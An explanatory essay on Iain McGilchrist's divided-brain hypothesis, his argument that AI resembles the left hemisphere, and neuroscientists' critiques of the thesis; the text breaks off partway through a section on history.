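# Iain McGilchrist's divided-brain thesis and his critique of AI

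## What The Master and His Emissary claims about the brain and the West

In *The Master and His Emissary* (2009), the British psychiatrist Iain McGilchrist argues for the hemisphere hypothesis, the claim that the two halves of the human brain differ in how they attend to the world, not in which tasks they perform. He also argues that Western culture has come to trust the left hemisphere's picture of the world over the right's. Critics dispute both claims, and since 2022 McGilchrist has extended them to artificial intelligence (AI).

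McGilchrist began as a literary scholar, teaching English at Oxford, where All Souls College elected him a fellow. He then trained in medicine and became a consultant psychiatrist and clinical director at the Bethlem Royal and Maudsley Hospital in London. As he recalls in *Can the divided brain tell us anything*, he had become unhappy with literary criticism because it made the implicit in poems explicit and replaced the one particular thing the poet had made with general ideas. In 1990 he heard the psychiatrist John Cutting lecture on patients with damage to the right hemisphere. The patients had trouble with these same things, the implicit, the unique and the bodily, and McGilchrist began collecting evidence.

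The first of the book's two parts is about the brain, and covers its asymmetry, language and music, and the relation between the hemispheres. In the second, McGilchrist looks for traces of that relation in Western culture from ancient Greece to the present.

The title comes from a parable in which the master stands for the brain's right hemisphere and the emissary for the left. A wise master rules a small domain so well that it grows too large for him to manage alone. He trains emissaries to act for him in the distant parts, and deliberately stays ignorant of the details they handle because he needs to keep his distance. The cleverest emissary mistakes this restraint for weakness. He comes to see himself as the master and uses his position to enrich himself, and the domain eventually falls into ruin. McGilchrist introduces the parable as a story in Nietzsche, but he later said on the interview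 series Buddha at the Gas Pump that he can't really find it there.

### From "what" to "how"

McGilchrist rejects nearly all of the popular picture of a logical, dependable left brain and a creative right brain. He argues that both hemispheres take part in reason, emotion, language, visual imagery and creativity, and that neither is male or female. In a new introduction for the book's tenth anniversary, McGilchrist (2022) writes that the left hemisphere is the more likely of the two to get angry, jump to conclusions or get stuck in denial. The right usually can't produce speech, but he credits it with understanding many of the subtler parts of language, such as metaphor and tone of voice.

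Neuroscientists had gradually abandoned the popular account of the two hemispheres. In the nineteenth century they located language on the left and thought of the right as more or less silent. Later they assigned words to the left and images to the right. Then they found that both hemispheres handle both, and many researchers stopped expecting lateralization (the degree to which a mental function depends more on one hemisphere than the other) to explain anything broader.

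McGilchrist accepts these findings but thinks the researchers were asking the wrong question. He wants to know the manner in which each hemisphere does things, as one might ask about a person, rather than what it does, as one might ask about a machine. He compares the hemispheres to a surgeon and a scrub nurse, who work on the same operation at the same time but have different roles.

He also says that the differences between the hemispheres are matters of degree. He compares them to the climates of Iceland and Indonesia, which are very different even though, by his figures, Iceland's warmest years are warmer than Indonesia's coolest. He describes only the usual arrangement of the brain, though he estimates that about 5 per cent of people don't have their speech centres on the left.

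### The seed and the predator

McGilchrist starts by asking why the brain, which works by making connections, is split almost all the way down the middle. The corpus callosum, the main band of fibres joining the two halves, connects only about 2 per cent of the neurons in the cortex. He adds that much of its effect is to reduce activity on the other side, and that it is proportionately smaller in bigger brains. To him this suggests that the two halves do things that would interfere with each other.

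A bird trying to eat is the easiest example of what those things might be. To pick a grain of corn out of the grit, it has to focus tightly on a small target that it already knows it wants. At the same time, it has to watch for predators and notice mates and other members of the flock. This second kind of attention has to be wide and not committed in advance to any particular object. McGilchrist compares the task to rubbing your tummy while patting your head, only worse. The bird has to attend in two different ways at once, and dividing one kind of attention between two objects wouldn't be enough.

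Two hemispheres make this possible. Each of a bird's eyes serves mainly the opposite side of the brain, so an observer can see the division. The bird uses its right eye (left hemisphere) to look for food and its left eye (right hemisphere) to keep a lookout. In some studies McGilchrist cites, birds that first spotted a predator with the right eye turned their heads to examine it with the left. In others, chicks that experimenters had kept from developing the normal lateralization were worse at using both kinds of attention.

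He thinks humans inherited the same division. On his account the left hemisphere supplies a narrow mode of attention, directed at a goal, and the right supplies a broad, open and vigilant one. (The neat pairing of eyes and hemispheres doesn't carry over, since each human eye sends signals to both sides.)

Humans also have large frontal lobes, which make up about 35 per cent of the brain, compared with 7 per cent in a dog. These allow a person to stand back from what is happening, both to plan how to outwit somebody and to recognise that the other person has interests and feelings too. Planning requires a simplified version of the situation, just as a general needs a map of the battlefield rather than a list of every plant on it. McGilchrist therefore argues that humans need a simplified version of the world more than birds do, and have a greater need to keep it separate from the real one.

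### Two pictures of the world

McGilchrist considers this more than a minor fact about information processing because he thinks attention comes before the other mental functions and determines what they have to work on. His example is a mountain. A navigator sees a landmark, a prospector a source of wealth, a painter a form with many textures, and somebody else the home of the gods. He denies that there is a "real" mountain behind these that one privileged way of looking would reveal. If attention has this much influence on what people find, two modes of attention will produce two different worlds.

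Narrow attention yields a world of separate things that are fixed, already familiar, removed from their surroundings and treated as examples of a type. Everything about them can be made explicit, which makes them easy to name and use. Broad attention yields a world of individual living beings that keep changing and are all connected with one another. Nobody ever fully grasps this world, and much of what matters in it stays implicit, as in a joke or the look on someone's face.

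McGilchrist says the left hemisphere deals in "re-presentation". He hyphenates the word to bring out its literal sense, which he explains in *Resist the Machine Apocalypse*, an essay for the magazine First Things, as presenting a thing again when it is no longer there. The right hemisphere, in his account, is in touch with the living presence of the thing. He likes to compare the two to a map and the country it maps. He considers maps useful because they leave almost everything out, but in *A Revolution in Thought* he worries about people who mistake the map for the world.

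People need both pictures, but McGilchrist does not think the two hemispheres should have equal standing. His main reason is the order in which he thinks experience is built up. The right hemisphere first takes in something new as a whole. The left then pulls it apart and makes its contents explicit. Finally, the right takes the results back into a fuller understanding of the whole. McGilchrist compares this to learning a piece of music. A pianist is drawn to the piece, spends weeks analysing its harmony and drilling the hard passages, and then has to forget all of that during the performance. He considers the analysis indispensable, but thinks things go wrong when people treat it as the last step.

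Another reason is that someone attending broadly can still notice a detail and see why it matters, while someone absorbed in the detail loses sight of the surroundings and has no sign that anything is missing. McGilchrist tends to describe this as a matter of character, saying that the left hemisphere, like the emissary, thinks it knows everything.

McGilchrist finds the same thing in neurological patients. After damage to the right hemisphere, some people insist that a paralysed limb is working normally, or deny that it is theirs. This is confabulation, a false account produced fluently and without intent to deceive, and he takes it to show what the left hemisphere does on its own. He also considers the right hemisphere the better guide in perception, judgment, social understanding and even the kind of intelligence that IQ tests measure. He does not oppose analysis or careful language, and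 in the anniversary introduction he calls the left hemisphere "a wonderful servant, but a very poor master."

### The drift to the left

Part Two applies all this to history. McGilchrist finds three periods in which Western culture drew on both hemispheres in balance: Greece from the sixth century BC, Augustan Rome, and Renaissance Europe in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries. In his summary in *A Revolution in Thought*, each culture flourished suddenly, remained stable for a few centuries at most, and then declined. It lost its inventiveness, its administration grew, and the pursuit of power displaced older values. Greece and Rome eventually collapsed, and he thinks the modern West has been on the same course since the Enlightenment.

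McGilchrist suggests something like a mechanism for Greece. He connects Greek theatre and science with the ability to stand back from the world, which the frontal lobes make possible. He argues that this distance required the hemispheres to work more independently. For a while each advanced in its own way and in harmony with the other, but people also became steadily more self-conscious, which made it harder for the hemispheres to co-operate. In his account, the balance later swings in both directions but moves further toward the left hemisphere over the long run.

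McGilchrist argues that the right hemisphere understands more than the left, yet the culture keeps drifting toward the left hemisphere's way of seeing. He gave three reasons for this drift in *The Divided Brain and the Making of the Western World*, a 2010 lecture at the RSA in London.

- The left hemisphere's account of things is very convincing, because it is consistent. It is consistent because it leaves out whatever doesn't fit.
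- The left hemisphere does the talking. McGilchrist calls it "the Berlusconi of the brain", after the Italian politician and media owner, because it controls the media. The right hemisphere has no voice with which to argue back.
- There is a "hall of mirrors" effect, which he considers more important. The more people live inside the left hemisphere's picture, the more they undercut and ironise the things that might have led them out of it. In the book he names these as nature, inherited culture, the body, the arts and religion.

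By the tenth anniversary, the list had grown to seven reasons. One of the additions is that narrow attention helps people get hold of things, which they find seductive. Another is that the right hemisphere is supposed to check theories against experience, but someone who looks up from a theory in a modern city sees concrete, straight lines and screens, an environment that already suits the left hemisphere. McGilchrist also thinks that such a culture gives influence to people who share its outlook, and they take it further in the same direction.

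McGilchrist uses left-hemisphere dominance in a culture to mean a habit of trusting one picture of the world over another, not a physical strengthening of the left hemisphere over 2,500 years. In the anniversary introduction, he compares this to a radio owner who listens to several stations at first but, after some years, only to one. The radio is the same, but its owner uses less of what it can do. He allows that brains have presumably changed a little, since they are always evolving, but that isn't his point. He also doesn't claim that the hemispheres caused the shift. Economics, politics, technology and much else cause cultures to change, and he claims to describe the pattern that the changes make.

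### The RSA lecture

Most people who know the thesis probably learned it from McGilchrist's RSA lecture and have not read the book. He gave the lecture on 17 November 2010 at a free public event held by the RSA, a London society for the arts, manufactures and commerce. In October 2011 the society released *The Divided Brain*, an animation of about twelve minutes that illustrates parts of the talk with a cartoonist's drawings. The culture blog The Marginalian had featured it by 21 October.

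In the talk, McGilchrist says that people code tools and machines in the left hemisphere, while the right has a disposition for living things. He says this holds even for left-handers, who use the right hemisphere to control the hand that holds the tool.

Later in the lecture he criticizes "the machine model", the idea that one can explain everything as a mechanism. He objects that nobody can prove by rational argument that rationality is a good way to look at the world, and that people trust it because they intuit that it helps. He adds, citing Pascal and apparently the logician Kurt Gödel (the transcriber wasn't sure of the name), that reasoning carried far enough reveals its own limits. He also says that modern life looks a lot like the left hemisphere's world, with its bureaucracy, surveillance cameras, preference for the virtual over the real, and piles of information that people are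 less and less able to use. He never mentions AI, and the machine in the lecture is a model that people apply to living things.

He ends with a quotation attributed to Albert Einstein, which calls the intuitive mind "a sacred gift" and the rational mind "a faithful servant", and says that society honours the servant and has forgotten the gift. The quotation suits the parable of the master and the emissary, but the words aren't Einstein's. Today in Science History's *Bob Samples Quotes* traces them to *The Metaphoric Mind* (1976), in which the American author Bob Samples freely interpreted Einstein's views, and reports that no verbatim version appears in Einstein's writings. The Marginalian (2012) also calls the line a likely paraphrase. Samples attributed only the gift and the servant to Einstein. The complaint that people in modern society "worship the servant and defile the divine" was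 his own.

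## How McGilchrist applies the thesis to AI

McGilchrist presented his argument to the AI industry in a keynote of about 25 minutes at World Summit AI in Amsterdam on 12 October 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT seven weeks later, so he wasn't reacting to the chatbots that many people now associate with AI. According to *AI World Summit 2022 Dr Iain McGilchrist on Artificial Intelligence*, a page on his website, Channel McGilchrist, the talk draws on *The Matter with Things* (2021), his second and much longer book about the hemispheres.

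In the talk, McGilchrist renamed AI "artificial information-processing" without explaining why. A reader of Psybertron's blog post *McGilchrist & Natural Information Processing* guessed that he thinks intelligence is more than processing information, whether in a machine or a brain. The blogger objected that living brains process information too, so the word "artificial" makes the wrong distinction. McGilchrist's later statements fit the reader's guess.

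According to Mind Matters (2024), McGilchrist developed the talk into the essay *Resist the Machine Apocalypse*. In it, he suggests that AI does much of what the left hemisphere does and is spreading this around the world "at frightening speed".

McGilchrist was blunter in an interview with Todd Pringle, who directs the Dakota Digital Academy in North Dakota, and the psychologist Michael Robinson. In the academy's *Rebalancing Our Brain*, an essay rather than a transcript, Pringle reports McGilchrist's warning that AI is the left hemisphere on steroids. Pringle himself sounds less certain. He writes about large language models, AI systems that learn from vast amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) and that developers then train further to follow instructions and solve problems. He wonders whether such a model contains an implicit picture of the world, and whether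 it might even lead people back to the sacred.

McGilchrist (2026) applies the thesis to AI most fully in *Boyle Lecture 2026*, which the journal Zygon printed. Most of the lecture is about God and truth, but the few pages on AI contain nearly all of his arguments about what AI is. He returned to the subject at a symposium in Savannah on 9 May 2026, where he gave two lectures, one on understanding and one on freedom. Ralston College, where he is chancellor, held the symposium and describes it in *AI and the Battle for the Soul* (2026).

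Across these talks and essays, McGilchrist makes three claims that he rarely separates:

1. AI is a product of a left-hemisphere culture.
2. AI works as the left hemisphere does.
3. AI will push people further in the same direction.

The three claims need different kinds of evidence, since the first is about history, the second about machines and the third about the people who use them. One can also be true while another is false. A government could use AI to watch everybody whether or not the AI resembled one hemisphere of the brain.

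### AI as a product of the culture

McGilchrist sees AI as one of several connected problems that come from the same way of thinking, which he wants people to change. In an interview with Darwin College, Cambridge, before a lecture there in 2024, he listed AI with inequality, bureaucracy and mental illness, and said that these apparently separate troubles form a coherent whole.

By the Boyle Lecture, AI had moved to the centre of the story. McGilchrist there calls it one of the left hemisphere's tools, and says that those tools aim only for more power. He thinks AI might turn out to be the left hemisphere's greatest push for unlimited power, and therefore its last. (He presumably means that nobody would be left in a position to make another.)

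He also offers a reason why such a culture would mistake its product for a mind. In a passage that appears in The Lamp's *Let the West Die*, he writes that the brain mechanisms that simplify the world in order to control it work against understanding it, and that people then take their success in manipulating the world as proof that they understand it. If he is right, a machine that manipulates information very successfully will seem to them to understand.

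This first claim depends on the historical drift toward the left hemisphere that McGilchrist describes in *The Master and His Emissary*. It is hard to test, because almost any powerful technology gives people control over something, and the plough would fit the description as well as AI does. It also explains little about how AI works, since people who want power might still build a machine that is good at context. McGilchrist needs his second claim to explain how AI works.

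### AI as a left hemisphere

McGilchrist draws four main likenesses between AI and the left hemisphere. The first is that both handle stand-ins for experience. In the First Things essay, he writes that the left hemisphere manipulates "tokens or symbols for aspects of experience", while the right is in touch with experience itself, including the body, the deeper emotions and whatever is implicit. He thinks AI has only the stand-ins. This applies his idea of re-presentation to machines. He uses "tokens" in its everyday sense, not the technical one.

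McGilchrist explained what he thinks AI lacks on Nate Hagens's podcast, in The Great Simplification's *TGS 217 Iain McGilchrist Transcript* (2026). French has two verbs for knowing, *savoir* for facts and *connaître* for experience. McGilchrist knows in the first sense that Paris is the capital of France, and he says AI knows that too. But he also lived in Paris for several years, and he thinks AI can't have any of the knowledge he got from that. In his view, it has no life, body or emotions, and it can't grieve or think about its approaching death. He compares it to the mechanical heads of the late eighteenth century, which had moving tongues and could produce speech, though he grants that AI is vastly more sophisticated.

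The second likeness is that both are closed systems. In the Boyle Lecture, McGilchrist calls the left hemisphere's realm "self-referring and hermetic", like that of AI, and says it can't reach outside its own system to see its limitations. Since he thinks new experience reaches the right hemisphere first, a left hemisphere on its own would have only what it already knows. In the 2024 essay he used the left hemisphere to explain AI, but here he uses AI to explain the left hemisphere. He made a similar comparison when he told the podcaster Jim Rutt, in *EP 333 Worldviews*, that the left hemisphere takes things as literally as a computer fed an English dictionary and a guide to syntax.

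Third, both are fast without understanding. McGilchrist accepts that AI carries out known procedures far more quickly and effectively than people do. He says the left hemisphere has the same advantage over the right in language and mathematics, where it calculates faster and more accurately. But the left hemisphere is worse at grasping the overall meaning of what somebody says and at estimating the rough answer to a sum, which he takes as a sign that it doesn't know what its answers mean. This is the easiest of the four likenesses to check, because it predicts that such a system should do well at exact procedures and badly at rough estimates and the gist of a remark.

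The last likeness between AI and the left hemisphere concerns values. McGilchrist follows the German philosopher Max Scheler in ranking them, with utility and power at the bottom, goodness, truth and beauty above, and the sacred at the top. He thinks people discover these values rather than invent them. In his account, the left hemisphere can tell that people care about beauty or goodness, but it sees these values only from the outside and explains them by their usefulness, as if friendship were valuable because it lowers blood pressure. McGilchrist says AI has the same limitation, but he gives this claim only one sentence, so its support has to come from his other reasons for thinking that AI has no inner life.

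Most of those reasons are about the body. According to Ralston College's *AI and the Battle for the Soul with Iain McGilchrist* (2026), he argued in Savannah that intelligence is necessarily embodied and relies on much that is unconscious, intuitive or procedural. That may be a good argument against machine understanding, but it fits awkwardly with his comparison of AI to the left hemisphere. The left hemisphere is living tissue and belongs to a person who has a body, has feelings and will die. If AI lacks these things, it differs from both hemispheres, and the lack doesn't make it more like the left one.

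### The inch and infinity

McGilchrist thinks that no amount of improvement would turn AI's imitation of understanding into real understanding. In the Boyle Lecture he says that you can simulate reality as closely as you like and be no nearer to achieving it than when you started. He compares this to stretching an inch to trillions of miles, which brings it no closer to infinity.

McGilchrist is right that lengthening an inch, even to a trillion miles, brings it no closer to infinity, because any finite length still falls infinitely short. But if the goal is a mile away, an inch that grows to half a mile has covered about half the distance. The analogy therefore rules out AI getting closer to understanding only if the gap between them is infinite, which his opponents would deny.

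McGilchrist also says that a simulation approaches reality "asymptotically", which doesn't fit with the inch, because the inch makes no progress at all. The series 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on approaches 1 asymptotically. It never reaches 1, but each step halves the remaining gap, which soon becomes too small to notice. An AI like this would never quite understand anything but could come as close as anyone liked, which is a much weaker conclusion than the one he wants.

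McGilchrist's view makes more sense as a claim that AI and reality are different kinds of thing than as a claim about the distance between them. On The Great Simplification, he described AI as being on the other side of a chasm from reality. A map of the Isle of Skye, where he lives, can become more detailed without ever getting wet. Simulated rain doesn't make anything wet either, but a program that simulates long division does divide the numbers. Describing AI's distance from reality doesn't settle whether understanding is more like rain or long division.

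In Savannah he discussed the larger question behind this with Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and computer scientist who looks for simple rules beneath nature's complexity. According to Ralston College's *AI and the Battle for the Soul* (2026), McGilchrist holds that reality exceeds computation and that consciousness depends on having a body and taking part in the world.

### What the words used to mean

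McGilchrist's other argument comes from the origins of two words. He says the "under" in "understanding" preserves an old sense of "among", which survives in the German phrase *unter Freunden*, "among friends". He derives "intelligence" from the Latin *inter* and *legere*, which he translates as "reading between, or among". He concludes that to be intelligent, or to understand, a person has to make human connections, read between the lines and notice what others leave unsaid. For him, this means placing oneself among several possibilities and judging which fits the context. He adds that the meaning of the context will always be human.

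McGilchrist's description of understanding as reading between the lines is attractive, but the etymology doesn't establish it. A word's origin is evidence of how people once thought about something, and they may have been wrong. The Latin also supports him less than it seems to, because *legere* can also mean to choose or pick out, and even a simple sorting program "chooses between" things. He excludes AI only at the last step of his argument, where he says that the context is always human. Without that step, he has named an ability, and we would have to test whether a machine has it.

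### What AI would do to people

The third claim requires a mechanism by which AI changes its users, and McGilchrist suggested one on The Great Simplification. People tend to repeat a way of attending when they find things that respond to it. AI, with its emphasis on data points, would reward narrow attention and lead people to confuse manipulating information with thinking. When Hagens asked what heavy use of AI would do to people's brains, McGilchrist replied that brains respond to whatever people give them, and mentioned findings that phones and social media affect the brains of children and teenagers. Those findings make his worry plausible, but they aren't about AI.

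He describes his more practical fears in the First Things essay. He thinks people are already losing skills to machines, and asks how they would cope if a war, a shortage or a long power failure took the machines away. He expects employers to replace workers because machines are cheaper, and he worries as much about the loss of daily human contact as about the lost jobs. He also doubts that automation saves time. He says a task that used to take a five-minute phone call can now take hours with a computer program, and that the staff at the end of the line must follow procedures so rigid that they might as well be machines.

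Surveillance worries McGilchrist more. He describes a future in which a state monitors where people go, what they buy, whom they meet and even the thoughts that show on their faces, and restricts their freedom accordingly. He says China has already realised this future. He sees no answer except an arms race in which the good side's AI holds off the bad side's, and he isn't sure who the good side would be. Once the AI of a "pernicious regime" is powerful enough, it could crush any resistance, and the tyranny would never end.

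McGilchrist feared total control before he became interested in AI. Near the end of *The Master and His Emissary*, in a passage that Vogel (2019) quotes on a consultancy's blog, he imagines a world that the left hemisphere has made for itself. Its people sort one another into categories and trust nobody, and its government distrusts them and seeks total control. AI adds the possibility that such a government could never fall.

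He also fears that people will come to see one another as machines. In the essay he compares this to schizophrenia, in which he thinks the left hemisphere is overactive and the right underactive. Patients may see the world in fragments and take other people to be machines or zombies. He retells a case from the psychiatrist R. D. Laing of a man who regarded his wife as an "it". When she laughed at a joke he told, the man took this as proof that she was a robot giving a conditioned response. McGilchrist thinks people may begin to see one another somewhat as this man saw his wife, if AI becomes the standard for human behaviour. He told Frymann Rouch (2024), in *Raging against the machine*, that "the opposite of life is mechanism", and that people are already embracing the idea that they are like machines.

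The comparison shows what he is afraid of, but a resemblance between a patient's outlook and a culture's doesn't show that the two have the same cause, or that using AI leads to either. McGilchrist also says that the belief that machines could become sentient comes with the belief that people are just machines. But someone who finds experience everywhere in nature might hold the first belief without the second, and McGilchrist himself told Rutt that everything in the cosmos experiences in some form. He therefore can't rule out sentient machines on the ground that matter feels nothing, and has to rely on the difference between machines and organisms. In the same interview, he says that the parts of an organism have no clear boundaries and affect one another in so many ways that nobody could predict its behaviour even in principle.

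McGilchrist has become gloomier about AI. In the 2024 essay he still hoped it could be an enormous help. In 2026 he told Rutt that society may well collapse, either because of the damage people have done to nature or because of AI, and that he thought AI was the more likely cause. He said the world could eventually recover from the environmental damage, but he didn't think it could recover from AI.

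### What he recommends

McGilchrist doesn't call for abolishing AI, and in the essay he says that its invention can't be undone unless civilisation breaks down. He mainly recommends that wisdom grow as fast as technical power. Otherwise, he says, progress is like handing machine guns to toddlers. He wants people to keep control of machines and to leave human affairs to humans, including every decision that affects people, because he regards all such decisions as moral and impossible to reduce to calculation. He completely opposes merging people with machines and calls that aim evil, though not the people who pursue it.

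McGilchrist considers control the purpose of AI, but he advises institutions that to succeed at it, people must give up a good deal of control over others. He compares managing talented researchers to gardening, since a gardener can't make a plant grow and can only give it good conditions or get in its way. He thinks managers should give researchers time and stop asking how many papers they have published lately or how close they are to a patent. He accepts that some researchers will let their managers down, but he thinks constant monitoring never produces more than mediocrity. He also recommends that individuals slow down. He told The Great Simplification that people need silence and time that looks unproductive, because new ideas come to those patient enough to listen for them.

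McGilchrist hopes above all that AI can help repair the damage industry has done to the living world, for example by finding ways to reduce the pollution of the seas or to generate power less destructively, though he adds that people should perhaps aim to use less power anyway. He is glad for machines to take over drudgery. As a doctor, he also welcomes AI's help in treating disease, provided that the quality of a life matters more in medicine than its length. In each case he wants AI to solve a specific technical problem and otherwise to stay out of people's daily lives as far as possible. The essay does not propose any laws, safety tests or limits on what companies may build.

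## Whether brain research and history support the thesis

McGilchrist's comparison of AI to the left hemisphere can explain something about AI only if the left hemisphere is roughly as he describes it. His critics mostly accept that the hemispheres differ, but they object that he combines many separate differences into two personalities.

One of these critics, the University of Auckland psychologist Michael Corballis, wrote in *Left Brain, Right Brain* (2014) that *The Master and His Emissary* "goes far beyond the neurological facts." One of his reasons came from brain imaging of people at rest. In some regions one side is more active than the other, and by how much varies from person to person. Researchers found four groups of regions in which this difference rises and falls together across people. The groups for language and internal thought leaned to the left, and those for vision and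 attention leaned to the right. But none of the four groups correlated with any other, so you can't predict how lopsided someone is for attention from how lopsided they are for language.

McGilchrist thinks that attention shapes everything else a hemisphere does. If it does, people whose broad attention depends more heavily on the right hemisphere should also show the other differences more strongly. But Corballis (2017), in *The Evolution of Lateralized Brain Circuits*, cites a study that found no correlation between right-sided spatial attention and left-sided language. McGilchrist could reply that he describes only the usual arrangement, in which vision and attention do favor the same hemisphere. That would be fair, but it wouldn't show that either causes the other.

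Corballis has a more mundane explanation for much of the asymmetry. Room in the skull is limited, and a brain that does everything in both hemispheres wastes space. In primates, he says, an area on the underside of the brain specialises in recognising faces. When people learn to read, the left side of that area becomes used for printed words, and face recognition ends up mainly on the right. This explanation doesn't require the left hemisphere to have an outlook that suits it to print.

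Michael Spezio, who teaches psychology and neuroscience at Scripps College in California, thinks the thesis is too vague to test. In *The Boyle Lectures and the Brain*, written in May 2026 after the Boyle Lecture, he complained that McGilchrist offers no definitions or measurements for checking his two ways of paying attention against evidence. He compares the thesis to the "triune brain", a theory that put a reptilian layer underneath two later ones. Theologians and therapists kept using that theory for decades after neuroscientists dropped it.

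Spezio had made a similar case in 2019, when the journal Religion, Brain & Behavior printed an article by McGilchrist with several responses. Prantik Kundu and Derek Smith had too. They called McGilchrist "too biased to finding whole hemisphere differences" and said the evidence didn't support two diametrically opposed kinds of attention.

Spezio also says that research has largely disproved the thesis, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it is untestable. Each criticism probably applies to a different part of the thesis. Nobody knows how to measure whether a hemisphere is in touch with the living presence of things, but researchers can test which hemisphere people need to understand a metaphor.

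### Describing a whole hemisphere

McGilchrist (2019), in *A response to commentators*, blamed almost all of the criticism on one misunderstanding. He said his critics thought he was locating functions in the brain, when he was describing what each hemisphere is like as a whole. For that purpose, he argued, even small differences are enough. He compared the hemispheres to a new Ferrari and an old banger, which can do much the same things, though someone choosing between them will want to know how they differ.

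That is a legitimate question, and he is right that a few contrary studies don't refute a generalization. But anyone who compares two large, complicated things and records only the differences will end up with a long list. The important question is whether the items on it belong together. McGilchrist thinks they do. He finds literalism, unreasonable optimism and a preoccupation with body parts all in the left hemisphere, and points out that nobody would have guessed in advance that they have anything in common.

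This is probably his best argument. It would be much stronger if people who had never heard of the thesis had done the sorting. He chose the categories himself, and when Kundu and Smith objected that these weren't the standard ones, he answered that the standard ones may be too narrow to capture what matters to a person.

The psychologist Fraser Watts accepted Spezio's summary of the brain scans in a reply published with Spezio's essay. But he thought that lesion studies, which infer what a region contributes from what people lose when it is damaged, generally favour McGilchrist. He added that readers are free to treat the two modes as a proposal in psychology rather than neuroscience, since people might well have two modes of attention even if both hemispheres contributed equally to each. On that reading, findings from split-brain patients and birds would no longer support the theory, and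 McGilchrist would have to show from ordinary behaviour that people have two modes of attention rather than some other number.

### Grain, shovels and porcupines

An experiment supports McGilchrist's starting example, the bird looking for grain. Lesley Rogers, Paolo Zucca and Giorgio Vallortigara (2004) had chicks pick out grain from pebbles while a model predator moved overhead. Some of the chicks came from eggs kept in the dark, which weakens lateralization because light reaching the embryo through the shell normally helps to establish it. These chicks were worse at finding grain and watching for the predator at the same time.

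McGilchrist lists similar findings from other animals. Cuttlefish, for instance, attack prey on their right and watch for predators on their left. These findings are good evidence that dividing attention between the two sides of the brain helps an animal survive, and Corballis himself describes asymmetry as widespread in the animal kingdom. They don't show that one side has the truer picture of the world, since a chick needs to find grain as much as it needs to notice a hawk.

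Some of the best evidence in people concerns reasoning. *Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies* (Marinsek, Turner and colleagues, 2014) reviewed studies of healthy people and several kinds of patient, and concluded that the left hemisphere tends to produce explanations while the right tends to check them. One well-known experiment involved a patient whose surgeons had cut the connection between his hemispheres. Researchers showed a chicken claw to his left hemisphere and a snow scene to his right. With his left hand, which the right hemisphere controls, he picked out a picture of a shovel. His left hemisphere, which controls speech, hadn't seen the snow. When the researchers asked him why he had chosen the shovel, he said you need one to clean out the chicken shed.

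Patients who deny their paralysis fit the same pattern. Marinsek and colleagues describe a study of 64 patients in which only those with damage to the right hemisphere still overestimated what they could do with a paralysed limb immediately after trying and failing to use it. Another patient believed that her left arm belonged to her mother. Researchers ran cold water into her left ear, which temporarily raises activity in the right hemisphere, and for up to two hours she recognised the arm as her own.

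Vadim Deglin and Marcel Kinsbourne (1996) came closer than most to testing what McGilchrist means by "how". They gave reasoning problems to psychiatric patients after electroconvulsive treatment had temporarily suppressed one hemisphere or the other. Some of the problems had false premises, including one that McGilchrist retells:

- All monkeys climb trees.
- The porcupine is a monkey.
- Does the porcupine climb trees?

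With her right hemisphere suppressed, the patient answered that the porcupine does, since it's a monkey. She knew that porcupines aren't monkeys, but the card said they were. With her left hemisphere suppressed, she rejected the premise and said that a porcupine is not a monkey.

McGilchrist takes this to show that the left hemisphere trusts the internal logic of a system over experience. But if the task is to say what follows from the premises, the first answer is correct. People need to be able to reason this way whenever they consider something they don't believe, for example to find out what's wrong with it. The experiment supports the hemisphere hypothesis's prediction that the two hemispheres approach the same question differently, but it doesn't show that the right hemisphere's approach is better.

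Some other findings in the review fit McGilchrist's thesis less well. When experimenters showed split-brain patients a set of scenes with a common theme, the left hemisphere later "remembered" unseen scenes that fitted the theme, while the right hemisphere's memory was accurate. McGilchrist could say that the left hemisphere prefers a general type to the particular case, but he also says that it's bad at getting the gist, and here it relied on the gist too much. Marinsek and colleagues also warn that they speak of whole hemispheres partly for brevity. The tendencies come from particular circuits and may not hold for everything else on that side.

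McGilchrist has better evidence for his claim about wholes and parts. Psychologists test this by showing people pictures such as a large H made up of small S's and asking them to report either the large letter or the small ones. Many studies link seeing the large letter to the right hemisphere and seeing the small ones to the left. In 2019 Spezio cited a study of hearing that found no such difference. McGilchrist replied that it had only 24 subjects and that its authors accepted the difference in vision. He seems to have won that exchange, but recognizing a large H is very different from understanding the living world.

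### Metaphor and intelligence

If the right hemisphere handles context and implicit meaning, damage to it should make metaphors hard to understand. In *A response to commentators*, McGilchrist said that damage to the right hemisphere has this effect but damage to the left does not, and he called the evidence "extensive, consistent and compelling."

Spezio answers with a lesion study by Eileen Cardillo, Marguerite McQuire and Anjan Chatterjee (2018). They asked 20 patients with left-hemisphere damage, 20 with right-hemisphere damage and 20 uninjured people to match metaphorical and literal sentences to their meanings. Both groups of patients did worse on the metaphors than on the literal sentences, and neither group did worse than the other. The individual patients who had trouble with metaphors but not with comparable literal sentences all had left-hemisphere damage.

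Spezio's other main source is a meta-analysis by Yanyang Huang and colleagues (2023), who pooled 30 brain-imaging studies with 480 participants. They found five regions, all in the left hemisphere, that were consistently active when people understood metaphors.

McGilchrist had already given two reasons to distrust results like Huang's. First, many experimenters use clichés, which he would expect the left hemisphere to handle. In a study he cites, "babies are angels" engaged the left hemisphere and "rainclouds are pregnant ghosts" engaged the right. Second, pooling studies picks out the spots where many of them overlap, so it can miss activity on the right if that activity is spread more widely and falls in a different place each time. Isabel Bohrn and colleagues suggested this in their own 2012 meta-analysis.

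Both are reasonable points about scans, but they are much weaker against the study by Cardillo's team, which used the method McGilchrist considers crucial for this question. He could still say that the right hemisphere matters specifically for fresh metaphors, but that is narrower than his original claim. Watts thinks the study is a reason to refine the theory rather than reject it. That seems fair to the theory as a whole, but the unqualified claim that only damage to the right hemisphere impairs metaphor looks wrong.

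McGilchrist's claim that the right hemisphere contributes more to IQ than the left is less well supported. Jan Gläscher and colleagues (2010) compared the location of brain damage in 241 patients with their general intelligence, the factor common to many different mental tests. Low scores were associated with damage to a scattered network in the frontal and parietal lobes and to the fibres connecting them, more of it on the left than on the right. Many of the tests use words, which may partly explain this pattern. Even so, the result, also from a lesion study, suggests the opposite of his claim.

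### What the hemispheres explain about history

The historical half of the book is harder to check, because researchers can't scan the brains of people who lived in, say, Augustan Rome. The philosopher A. C. Grayling, in *In Two Minds*, praised the book as erudite and beautifully written but thought that brain science was still far too coarse to support such large conclusions. He also argued that if the West has really moved from the right hemisphere to the left, then the right-hemisphere world was one in which most people were ignorant and superstitious peasants who worked a strip of land under the local baron and priest.

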